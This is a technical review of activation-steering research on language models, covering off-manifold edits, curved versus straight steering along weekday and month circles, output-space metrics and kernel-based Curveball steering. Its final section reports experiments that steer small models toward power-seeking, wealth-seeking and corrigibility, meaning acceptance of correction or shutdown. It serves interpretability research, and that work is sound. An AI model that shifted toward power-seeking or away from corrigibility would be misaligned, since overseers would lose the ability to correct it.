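How far an edited activation lies from natural ones, and how the later layers respond to it, are more useful tests of whether it is off-manifold than whether any prompt produces it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions about the model's weights and nonlinear functions, a steered activation matches no prompt's activation with probability 1. Prompts are countable, so they produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space. For the same reason, all but countably many points on a fitted circle match no prompt's activation, so curved steering has no advantage when the test is an exact match.

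Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how far edited activations lie from natural ones. They tested three common interventions, which were adding a difference of averages, rebuilding an activation with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping a subspace found by DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must travel to match another set. For all three interventions, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

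Distance from the manifold doesn't by itself make an experiment misleading. Grant and colleagues regard a displacement as harmless to many claims if the later computation gives the same result with and without it. The simplest case is a displacement in the nullspace of the next weight matrix. Another is a change in the size of a coordinate when the later layers use only its sign. In Engels and colleagues' sweep, Mistral's answer followed the angle even far from the weekday circle, so the radius seems to have little effect on the top answer. If so, the edited Thursday activation gives a wrong answer because of its angle of 136.4 degrees, not its radius of 1.76.

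Whether a displacement is harmless also depends on the claim. A change of radius may change the probabilities without changing the top answer. That would undermine a claim about the model's confidence, but not a claim about which day it outputs.

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how an edit can produce the expected answer in the wrong way. The network receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

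- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Class A contains the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the average of B from the average of A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
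|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B + steering vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B + steering vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector moves both B activations into class A, so the experiment appears to succeed. In the first case, however, the change depends entirely on unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the network normally uses this unit to recognise class A.

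As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited activation onto the nearest weighted average of natural activations from the target class. Here the projection gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), unit 3 becomes inactive, and the score drops to zero. But the network doesn't assign this point to class A, even though it is the average of the two natural A activations. The weekday circle has the same problem. The midpoint of a chord is already a weighted average of two real days, so if the natural activations include all seven days, the projection would leave it where it is. Bringing a point back to a ring requires a method that accounts for the hole in the middle.

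An edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, to the network, along with a context signal that favours it. After the edit that activates unit 3, the network switches from A to C when this signal exceeds 0.75. With natural activations, the threshold is at least 1.25, so tests with a signal below 0.75 would not reveal the difference.

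One proposed test of whether a divergence is harmless starts with the natural activations nearest to the edited one. The researcher fits a flat patch to them with PCA, takes the part of the edit that sticks out of the patch, and adds it to many other natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, the divergence counts as harmless. The test can miss effects in contexts that nobody tried. It can also be too strict when the manifold is a circle, as with days of the week. A vector that pushes Monday straight outwards pushes most other days sideways, so it would fail the test even if the radius had no effect on the answer.

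Another option is to train interventions to diverge less. Grant and colleagues added a penalty when training a DAS subspace that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In small artificial networks, alignments trained on some classes with this penalty alone transferred better to other classes than ordinary DAS did, and the amount of divergence in training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. This suggests that divergence makes alignments generalize less well in practice, although hidden units can still become active when the distance is smaller.

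### Where a straight direction works, and at what strength

Adding a fixed vector should work when it changes the output by the same amount from every starting point. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this pattern for personality traits. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make a given statement, such as one typical of a narcissist, and measured the probability of the answer that fits the trait. They varied the strength m of a steering vector and the number N of example answers in the prompt, then fitted

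log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where a, b, γ and α are constants for each trait. The vector thus adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt. If one unit of strength adds 1, it multiplies the odds by about 2.7, both for a prompt with no examples and for one with fifty.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average probabilities at strengths left out of the fit. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, but steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct. A straight direction suits a yes-or-no trait because the edit only has to move the model towards one of two answers, not pass through other values in order or return to its starting point.

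The formula holds only over a limited range of strengths. Bigelow and colleagues observed the expected pattern between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two traits related to moral nihilism. At much larger strengths, even with many examples in the prompt, the probability moved towards 50%, which is what guessing would give.

Steering can also fail because the added vector is too large, even if the concept isn't curved. Researchers can test for this by scaling the vector down. Excessive size can't explain the weekday example, where the vector is exactly as long as one real step and still moves Thursday backwards.

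A norm-matched random control adds a random vector of the same length as the edit, to test whether the result of a large edit depends on its direction or only on its size. Srivastav (2026) used such controls in *Steering the Language Axis* when steering models between languages. The steering direction was the principal component that best separated the activations for the two languages. In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav shifted the activations along this direction by five times the average distance between English and Chinese. The share of Chinese characters in the output rose to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal length. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random vector reduced it only to 86.6%.

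These controls show that a large disturbance isn't enough to switch the language. They don't show that the edited activations are natural, and they would be weak controls for edits along a circle. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 2% of its length along any given direction, so it barely moves a point within the circle's plane. A stricter control for a weekday edit would be a step of the same length in a different direction within that plane.

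The language experiments also show that steering can change the target property and still make the model's answers worse. On 200 school science questions, the model answered 92.0% correctly without steering. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese in 98.0% of cases, but its accuracy fell to 80.5%, mostly because some responses lacked a valid final answer. With strong steering, all the responses were in Chinese and none contained a valid answer. Srivastav found that a straight direction could switch between English and Chinese in all seven models tested, which ranged from about 1 to 27 billion parameters, but the layers and strengths that worked differed between models.

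### Overlapping concepts and differences between prompts

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains unreliable steering without appealing to curvature. It assumes that every concept is a straight direction but that these directions overlap. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so some must overlap if a model represents more than d concepts. When directions overlap, adding a vector for one concept also changes others, and the result depends on which concepts are already present in the prompt.

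For each prompt, they define an axis from the original activation to one that expresses the target concept. They split the steering vector into a part along this axis and a part at right angles to it. According to their hypothesis, some directions at right angles to the axis help the concept to appear and others hold it back. (The cylinder in the title describes this arrangement around a single prompt. It isn't a feature manifold on which each position represents a value.)

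They tested this with 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. With the perpendicular part of the vector left in place, the concept appeared at lower strengths, but the text became incoherent sooner. Removing that part gave the most stable text but also shortened the vector, so a weaker push could explain part of both results.

Gao and colleagues then compared pairs of prompts. If the axis determined how a prompt responds, prompts with similar axes should need similar steering strengths before the concept appears. They found no such relationship (correlation −0.034), which they interpret as evidence that the helpful directions depend on a hidden mixture of concepts. The same result could arise if the responses were noisy or the axis left out some other important property of the prompt, so it doesn't establish that overlap is the cause.

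The effect of a steering vector varies across prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that vectors with a positive average effect still shifted 29 to 43% of individual samples in the wrong direction, depending on the type of prompt used to compute the vector. This is compatible with the excellent fit that Bigelow and colleagues obtained, because each of their data points is an average over 100 prompts, and a formula can predict that average well even if many individual prompts deviate from it.

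In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for properties of the training activations that predict such failures. Using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviours.

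The weekday circle would fail the first of these checks, since the seven vectors from one day to the next have an average cosine similarity of −0.17. But noise or overlapping concepts can also make the vectors point in different directions, so a low score doesn't establish that there is a curve. On a curve, the direction should change with position. Each next-day vector is turned 51.4 degrees from the one before, so neighbouring days need similar vectors and distant days need different ones. Noise would produce no such order, and if concepts overlap, the errors should depend on which other concepts are in the prompt. Researchers can look for this order when they know each activation's position on the curve. The behaviours in Braun's study have no known coordinate for sorting the prompts, so the three explanations are much harder to separate.

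## Steering along a fitted curve and checking the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations between the same pairs of values along a fitted curve and along a straight line, and compared the model's outputs at every point on the way. They then reversed the test by choosing a sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it.

### Two paths between the same values

Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about days, months, letters and ages. The day and month questions ask which one comes a given number of steps after another. The letter questions ask which letter is one or two places along the alphabet from another. The age questions give Alice's age and ask for the age of Bob, who is up to ten years older. For each correct answer, the researchers averaged the layer 28 activations at the last token, then fitted a spline through the averages.

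Let hₐ and h_b be the average activations for two values, uₐ and u_b their intrinsic coordinates, and s the spline, which turns a coordinate into an activation. As t goes from 0 to 1, the paths are

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)hₐ + t·h_b

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)uₐ + t·u_b)

Linear steering interpolates the activations, and manifold steering interpolates the coordinates. Each path has 50 points. At every point, the researchers wrote the activation into 16 prompts, ran the remaining layers and recorded the next-token probabilities. The prompts had different correct answers, so even the first point of a path from Monday usually replaced an activation for some other day. They used all 42 ordered pairs of days of the week and up to 50 random pairs in each of the other tasks.

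The straight path replaces the whole activation, while the curved path changes only 64 principal components. This difference hardly matters for weekdays and letters. Those tasks have 49 and 48 prompts, whose activations vary along fewer than 64 directions, so the 64 components capture all the variation between prompts. The 909 age prompts can vary along many more directions, so part of any advantage the curved path has for ages could come from leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

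### A curve through the model's outputs

To judge whether an output is natural, the researchers also fitted a curve to the outputs. They added up the probabilities of the different spellings of each day, put all remaining probability into an "other" category, and averaged the resulting distributions by correct answer. They then took the square root of every probability. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the squares of these new numbers do too, so each distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two such points, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance:

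d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

Suppose the model puts 80% on the right day and 10% on each neighbour. The output for Monday is then at a distance of 0.66 from the output for Tuesday, 0.95 from Wednesday's and 1 from Thursday's. If the model were certain of every answer, all these distances would be 1 and the outputs would have no weekly order. The circle in the outputs therefore depends on the small probabilities given to neighbouring days.

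A spline drawn directly through points on a sphere would cut beneath the surface, where the squares no longer sum to 1. The researchers therefore projected the points onto a plane that touches the sphere near their centre, fitted the spline there and mapped it back to the sphere, which gave them the behaviour manifold. Like the curve through the activations, it passes exactly through the averages and interpolates between them. "Natural" means close to this curve, even if no ordinary prompt produces an output halfway between two days.

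### Comparing distances on the two curves

If the activations and outputs share a geometry, values far apart along one curve should be far apart along the other. For weekdays, distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when the researchers measured distances between activations in a straight line. For months, the correlation was 0.89 with curved distances and 0.53 with straight ones, and for ages it was 0.999 and 0.36.

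The 0.999 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because measuring distance along two curves that visit the same values in the same order builds in much of the agreement. Suppose the 91 ages were random points in a high-dimensional space, joined by a curve in numerical order. Any two points would be about equally far apart in a straight line, but the distance along the curve would grow with the number of ages between them. Distances along the output curve grow in the same way, so the correlation would be close to 1 even though the points were placed at random. The lower correlation for months suggests that spacing has some effect too. A fairer baseline would compare straight-line distances between activations with straight-line distances between outputs.

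### Scoring the outputs along a path

The steering results are harder to get by construction, because the edited activations have to pass through the rest of the model. Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by its cumulative energy. At each of the 50 points, they took the output distribution p and the nearest distribution q on the behaviour manifold, computed the Bhattacharyya distance

−ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

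and added up the results. A lower total means more natural outputs.

| Task | Energy, curved | Energy, straight | Equivalent misplaced probability, curved | Equivalent misplaced probability, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 9.2% | 24.3% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 18.8% | 41.7% |

The last two columns express the average distance per point as the share of probability that an otherwise natural output would have to move to answers with no probability on the behaviour manifold. For weekdays, both paths stay fairly close to natural outputs on average, although the straight path may stray much further near its middle. For ages, even the curved path is far from natural outputs.

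On average, the straight path has 2.8 times the energy of the curved one. But the energy doesn't measure whether the path makes progress or passes through the days in order. A path that stayed at Monday would have almost zero energy, and so would one that jumped from Monday to Friday in a single step. Interpreting the energy therefore also requires looking at the sequence of answers.

### Jumps between distant days

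Under manifold steering, the most probable answer passes through the values in order. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the work with an interactive demonstration, gives the example of steering from Monday to Friday. Along the curve, probability moves to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday, while along the straight line some of it goes to words that aren't days. The researchers say linear steering typically produces "teleportation", in which the output jumps from the starting value to a distant one, skipping those in between.

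A circular arrangement alone wouldn't produce such a jump between Monday and Thursday. In the earlier example, where each day's logit was 5 times the dot product of the edited point and that day's position, Tuesday and Wednesday still ranked first near the middle of the chord. Suppose that each day's average activation also contains a component unique to that day, which adds 3 to that day's logit. Halfway along the chord, the logits for Monday and Thursday each include half of this bonus and equal 1.75, while those for Tuesday and Wednesday equal 1.00. The top answer therefore switches directly from Monday to Thursday, as it would with any bonus above about 1.5.

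The jumps and the ordered sequence under manifold steering are therefore both compatible with seven partly separate labels. The spline passes exactly through the average activation for Tuesday, which should produce "Tuesday" whether or not the seven averages form a circle. A chain of short straight lines from each average to the next would pass through the same days in the same order. Comparing the spline with that chain would show whether its curvature matters, whereas comparing it with a single chord mainly shows that it helps to pass through the intermediate days.

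A researcher could also fit the spline to the even ages only and check whether steering along it produces the odd ones. If it did, the choice of points would no longer explain the order of the outputs.

### A comparison with matched edits

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the four tasks, intervening on the same 64 components for both paths. Their energy scores are on a different scale, so they can only be compared within the study.

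| Task | Energy, straight | Energy, curved | Points where the top token is a valid answer, straight | Same, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 12.5% | 17.7% |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 40.7% | 47.6% |

The curve no longer has a large advantage. Its energy is 11% lower than the straight path's for letters but 10% higher for ages. The weekday comparison is weak evidence about the shape of the path, because neither path steers the model properly. The top token is hardly ever a day, and the intended day gets only 4.9% of the probability at the end of the path.

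The larger set of prompts may be responsible. Oozeer and colleagues used 21 wordings of each weekday question, so the 64 components have to describe differences in wording as well as in the answer, and the unchanged part of the activation may still carry the old answer. Their letters result is more informative because the model usually continues with a letter, but the intended letter gets only 6% at the end. The study shows that the benefit of a curve depends on how well the chosen components capture the concept, but it doesn't refute the original result.

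### From outputs back to activations

In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 points on the behaviour manifold between two values and looked for an activation path that would produce those outputs. The path was a spline with ten adjustable control points, which could move only within the first 32 principal components. An optimiser started from a straight line, with no information about the curve through the activations. It adjusted the control points to minimise the squared Hellinger distance between actual and intended outputs, averaged over 16 prompts.

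The researchers call the resulting path the pullback. They measured how closely it followed the fitted activation curve using an R² based on the distance from each point on the path to the nearest point on the curve. They scored a straight line the same way.

| Task | R², pullback | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

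The pullback bends towards the fitted curve in every task. This is better evidence than the distance correlations because the optimiser could have ended up elsewhere. In the age task, however, more than half of the variation is unexplained, possibly because ten control points are too few to follow a curve through dozens of ages.

Two details of the method make the agreement look closer than it is. The R² measures agreement only in the directions the fitted curve spans, so it ignores any departure perpendicular to them. Also, a distribution over seven days and "other" has seven independent numbers, while the path can move in 32 dimensions, so for small changes at least 25 directions have no effect on the output. The optimiser therefore largely leaves the path's positions along those directions at their straight-line values.

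For months, letters and ages, the researchers also had to penalise activations of unusual length to stop the optimiser from drifting into what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". Evidently, activations far from the fitted curve can also produce the intended outputs. The reverse test shows that, from a sensible starting point, the optimiser finds one solution that follows a path near the curve, but not that natural outputs require on-manifold activations.

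### Grids and cylinders learned from the prompt

The model learned the order of days and ages in training. To test arrangements it couldn't have learned there, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid. Each prompt listed 2,048 words from a random walk that moved between neighbouring squares and never went straight back to the square it had just left. To predict the next word, the model had to infer from the prompt which words were neighbours.

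The researchers fitted a surface to the average activations for the 25 squares, using the known grid positions as its two coordinates. The surface is roughly part of a sphere, because the walk visits inner squares more often than outer ones. Changing one coordinate moved the predicted position up or down within its column, and changing the other moved it sideways. Linear steering again made the predicted position jump between the endpoints. A 9-by-9 cylinder, which is cyclic in one direction, gave similar results.

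Distances along the surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs for both shapes. Straight-line distances reached 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder, so the improvement is smaller than for ages. Independent control of two coordinates is the more valuable result. The test also comes closer to editing an internal variable than the weekday test, because the model has to predict a neighbour of the current position instead of just naming it. However, the surface is fitted through the average activation for every square, so a route along a column passes through the right squares by construction, as the weekday curve does with the right days.

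A second coordinate also appears for weekdays when the sums get harder. In layer 70 of the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers grouped the activations by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles made a curved tube. Steering around the circles for the first three groups kept the days in order, but the probability was more spread out with each successive group. Position around the circle therefore selects the day, while position along the tube tracks the model's uncertainty.

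### A car on a hill

Wurgaft and colleagues applied the same method to a small recurrent network they had trained to predict the next frame in a video of a car trying to get out of a valley. They fitted a curve to the network's 64-number activations according to the car's position, then steered from a position of −0.4 to 0.4 in 20 steps. When they steered along the curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight line instead, the car was blurred or in an ambiguous place before it jumped to its destination.

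The numerical results look even stronger. Distances along the curve correlated with distances between outputs at over 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. This gap is partly because the curve almost closes on itself, since the network gives similar activations to the wall on the left and the goal on the right. In the reverse test, the pullback was on average 0.29 from the fitted curve, compared with 2.22 for the straight line.

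However, the "outputs" in these two measurements are position probabilities that the researchers calculated from the activation itself, not from the predicted frames. They measured the activation's distance to 128 points on the fitted curve and gave nearer points higher probabilities, so the probabilities depend on the curve by definition. In a 64-dimensional space, distances to that many points can determine an activation, so an optimiser that matches the probabilities has to return to the curve. The predicted frames are the independent evidence, and they do support the curved path.

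### Steering as a choice of metric

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three methods as different ways of measuring length in activation space. A Riemannian metric assigns a matrix G to each point, and a short step d from that point has the length √(dᵀGd). The shortest path between two activations, called a geodesic, then depends on G. They propose three choices:

- **Flat:** G = I, the identity matrix. Every direction counts equally everywhere, so the shortest path is a straight line. This gives linear steering.
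- **Density:** G = I/(αρ + β), where ρ is high where the model's ordinary activations are common, and α and β are positive constants. Steps through empty regions are long, so the shortest path stays among ordinary activations. This gives manifold steering.
- **Pullback:** G = JᵀgJ + εI. The matrix J describes how the output changes with each component of the activation, and g measures distance between outputs. A step is long if it changes the output a lot. The small constant ε gives some length to steps that don't change the output at all.

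Under the density metric with α = 0.99 and β = 0.01, a step has its ordinary length where ρ is 1 and ten times that length where ρ is 0. On a weekday circle of radius 1, the arc from Monday to Thursday has an ordinary length of 2.69, and the chord 1.95. If the whole circle is densely populated and its inside is empty, the chord's length under the metric is almost 19.5, so the arc is much shorter.

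Gupta and colleagues found seven separate clusters in web text, so real weekday activations may not meet that condition. Crossing the gaps between neighbouring clusters would then be heavily penalised too, and whether the arc would still have the lowest penalty would depend on the width of the clusters and the values of α and β. The steering experiments don't settle this, since they follow a spline and don't measure the density.

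The pullback metric has a different complication. If all outputs are allowed, the shortest path from Monday to Thursday skips the days in between. In the earlier example, each output puts 80% on one day and 10% on each neighbour. On the sphere of square roots, the path through Tuesday and Wednesday covers about 167 degrees, while the direct path covers 90. Halfway along the direct path, Monday and Thursday have 40% each, and Tuesday and Wednesday have only 5% each.

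Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by restricting the outputs to the behaviour manifold. In their car experiment, the activation path left the fitted curve when they allowed any distribution over positions, and returned to it as they increased the penalty for leaving the behaviour manifold. The ordered path therefore comes from the curve they fitted to the outputs, and the metric then carries it back to the activations.

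Oozeer and colleagues calculated the pullback metric directly for weekdays, without restricting the outputs to the curve. The energy fell to 0.0085, about a twelfth of the energy of their other paths, and the top token was a day at every point. At the end of the path, the intended day came first for 76% of pairs, compared with 29% for the straight line and the spline.

The metric can't explain the better endpoint, because all three paths have the same target, an average activation. But the pullback path replaces the whole activation, whereas the other two replace only 64 components. The right comparison would be a straight line that also replaced the whole activation, which Oozeer and colleagues name as a follow-up. The low energy is also easier to achieve than it seems, because the intended day receives only 20% of the probability at the end, not far above the 14% of an even split, and outputs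 this spread out all lie close together.

*FishBack* (2026) applies the same idea to a single push instead of a path. Turning a probe q into a steering vector requires a metric M, and the resulting push is proportional to M⁻¹q. Adding the probe's own weights amounts to choosing M = I. *FishBack* instead derives M from how strongly each direction changes the model's predictions, so that steering can change the concept while disturbing unrelated predictions as little as possible. This uses Yao and colleagues' distinction between directions for reading and directions for writing.

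### Editing an answer the model has already found

Llama 3.1 8B has only three layers after layer 28. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model finishes adding days and months around layer 18. By layer 28, the last token already holds an answer, and steering replaces it with another. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the geometry would be fully formed, and they leave controlling intermediate variables to future work.

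With only three layers left, a smooth path is likely to produce smooth outputs whatever the activations represent. If those layers only passed the activation on, each logit would change gradually along any smooth curve, even one drawn through seven unrelated vectors.

To test how much the layer matters, Gupta and colleagues moved around two different circles using the same weekday questions. Moving around the circle of answers at the last token in layer 28 changed the output smoothly. Moving around the circle of starting days at the weekday's own token in layer 2 produced the same steps as their main experiment, which used other sentences. In that experiment, the steps became more pronounced as the edit's effect passed through successive layers.

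The steps could simply result from the model having to choose among seven words. To check this, Gupta and colleagues removed all weekday tokens from the output distribution and measured how the rest of it changed. The effect was weaker, but the seven peaks remained.

The two edits change different variables, the starting day in layer 2 and the answer in layer 28, so the results don't contradict each other. But the smooth outputs from layer 28 can't show that the model treats the weekday as continuous while still computing with it.

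The tasks also make a close match between activations and outputs more likely, because the answers are the concept values themselves. An activation that leads to the output "Tuesday" should resemble that output. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this and say the connection would be less direct for a concept such as flattery or refusal.

The spline also needs considerable supervision. Oozeer and colleagues note that it requires a label for each prompt, an order for the values and a decision about whether the curve closes. For days and months, the angles of the averages supply the order. The steering tests for weekdays use the same 49 questions as the curve, so they don't show whether it would work for questions worded differently.

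Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that geometry is "the proper object for enabling principled control". They have good evidence for control over the next word in these tasks, since steering along the curve gives ordered answers, while steering along a single straight line makes the answers jump. Showing how the model computes the answer requires edits made before it adds the offset, such as those Engels and colleagues made to the starting day.

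## Curved steering when the concept has no known coordinate

A spline can be fit to weekdays because their labels and order are known. For traits such as enthusiasm or power-seeking, a researcher usually has only examples with the trait and examples without it. Several methods aim to improve on a steering vector by learning an edit from such examples or from unlabeled activations. When one succeeds, it may be because the concept lies on a curve, or because the method has extra adjustable parameters, which could help even if the concept were flat.

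### A straight shift among squares and products

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, move activations along a straight line in a larger space, so that the path back in activation space can bend. They use kernel PCA, which amounts to running PCA on a longer list that includes products of an activation's components. Their kernel is

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ

with a degree p of 2 or 3. For activations of two numbers, with p = 2 and γ = 1, the kernel equals the dot product of two lists of the form

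(1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂)

An activation of Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, so this list would have about 2.1 million entries. Kernel PCA uses only the dot products between training examples, so it never builds the list.

Let φ(a) be the first 20 kernel components of an activation a. Let ẑ be a vector of length 1 pointing from the average φ of the examples without the trait to the average of those with it. At each generated token, the edit is

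new a = φ⁻¹(φ(a) + αẑ) + r, where r = a − φ⁻¹(φ(a))

The residual r holds everything that the 20 components can't rebuild. Adding it back keeps that information and leaves the activation unchanged when the strength α is 0. The method assumes that a low-degree polynomial captures the shape of the data and that one direction in kernel space suits every prompt. The same α can still move two activations by different amounts and in different directions, because φ and its inverse are nonlinear.

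### The way back is only approximate

Most points in kernel space don't correspond to any activation. Suppose an activation is a single number x, so that the kernel's list is (√2x, x²), leaving out the constant. The numbers −2 and 2 become (−2.83, 4) and (2.83, 4). Halfway between them is (0, 4), but no number has both x = 0 and x² = 4. Two numbers, −1.73 and 1.73, tie for the closest match. If the inverse always returned the closest match, moving smoothly from the first point to the second would make the activation jump from −1.73 to 1.73 at the midpoint.

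For their synthetic data, Raval and colleagues avoid such jumps by averaging the training activations, giving more weight to those whose kernel components are closer to the target:

weight of example i = exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖²/2σ²)

By default, σ is the median distance between training examples. For the language models, the paper describes a regression from kernel components back to activations, but it also describes the weighted average as more stable for steering, so it is unclear which inverse produced the main results.

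Averaging causes a different problem on a circle. It makes the inverse inaccurate, which can leave much of the old value in the residual. Suppose the training activations are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and take the simplest case, in which the kernel components are just the two ordinary coordinates. With the default σ, the inverse averages over most of the circle, so it maps the point (1, 0) to (0.24, 0) and leaves a residual of (0.76, 0). If we shift the point to the opposite side, the inverse gives (−0.24, 0), and adding the residual gives (0.52, 0). The edit should have produced (−1, 0), but the activation still has its original angle. A smaller σ would reduce the error.

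### A ratio meant to measure curvature

To show that activations are curved, Raval and colleagues compare two distances. They train several variational autoencoders, networks that compress an activation into a short code and then rebuild it. Each decoder, the half that rebuilds activations, determines how far the activation moves when the code changes slightly. This gives a pullback metric on the codes, from which they calculate geodesics. Their distortion ratio is

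R = length of the geodesic / straight-line distance between the two codes

averaged over 500 random pairs for each concept. They expect values near 1 if the activations are flat. For self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown), many pairs had much larger values.

However, the two distances are in different units, because the geodesic's length is a distance in activation space and the denominator is a distance between codes. Suppose the activations lie on a straight line and the decoder multiplies each code by three. The ratio is then 3 for every pair, although nothing is curved. The ratio would also vary between pairs if the decoder stretched a flat plane more in one direction than in another.

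The published ratio can't distinguish bending from a change of scale, so a value well above 1 isn't enough to reject a flat representation. Dividing the length of the curved path by the straight-line distance between the activations would avoid this problem. For Monday and Thursday on the weekday circle, the arc is 1.38 times as long as the chord. The largest possible ratio on a circle is 1.57, for opposite points.

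### A sphere with adjustable curvature

Raval and colleagues also built artificial data with a known shape. They placed two classes on separate patches of a sphere with radius 10/κ, so a larger κ means a more curved surface. They mapped the points into 512 dimensions with a random matrix and added a little noise. They then steered points from one class to the other, with κ between 0.1 and 20 and steering strengths between 0 and 20.

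Curveball and linear steering performed similarly at curvatures below κ = 2, but linear steering deteriorated sharply above about κ = 8. Above κ = 10, Curveball's points were about three times closer to the surface than linear steering's, as measured by distance to neighbouring training points. Across all settings, Curveball came at least as close as linear steering to the centre of the target class 72.9% of the time.

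But raising κ also shrinks the sphere. Its diameter is 200 times smaller at the highest curvature than at the lowest, while the linear pushes stay the same length. Linear steering may therefore fail at high κ because it overshoots a small target. Curveball's inverse averages training points, so even a very large α can't move the rebuilt part of the activation outside the range of the data. A fairer test would keep the distance between the classes fixed, vary only how much the surface bends, and stop the linear push at the target class.

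### Gains and losses in two small models

In the language models, Raval and colleagues compared Curveball with steering along the normalised difference between the two class averages. This is a good linear baseline because *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports that mean differences beat linear directions from PCA or a classifier on most tasks. For four behaviours, the models chose between two answers. For example, one question asked whether the model would like access to users' preferences and chat history, and the power-seeking answer was yes. For four tones, a judge model scored open-ended responses from 0 to 100. The table gives the increase in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, or in the judge's score for the tone.

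| Concept | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100.0 | 85.0 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
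| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100.0 | 61.0 |

Curveball does better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on the two-choice questions. On tone, it does better in three, worse in four and the same in one. In Llama, tone scores rose by an average of 49 points with linear steering and 28 with Curveball. In Phi, they rose by 80 with linear steering and 91 with Curveball.

In Phi, the same kind of linear vector raised every tone by at least 61 points but barely changed any of the two-choice answers. This difference needs an explanation. Linear steering might have worked better on the two-choice answers with a different layer or a wider range of strengths. If so, the large gap for corrigibility would be due more to a weak linear baseline than to curvature.

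Curveball also had more settings to choose from. A grid search covered 63 polynomial kernels (three degrees, seven coefficients and three bias terms) as well as other kernel types. Raval and colleagues selected the kernel that best reconstructed held-out activations, so they didn't tune it directly on the steering scores. Their steering table compares Curveball only with the plain vector. The most useful control would be a degree-1 kernel with the same 20 components, inverse and residual, because it would remove only the polynomial terms.

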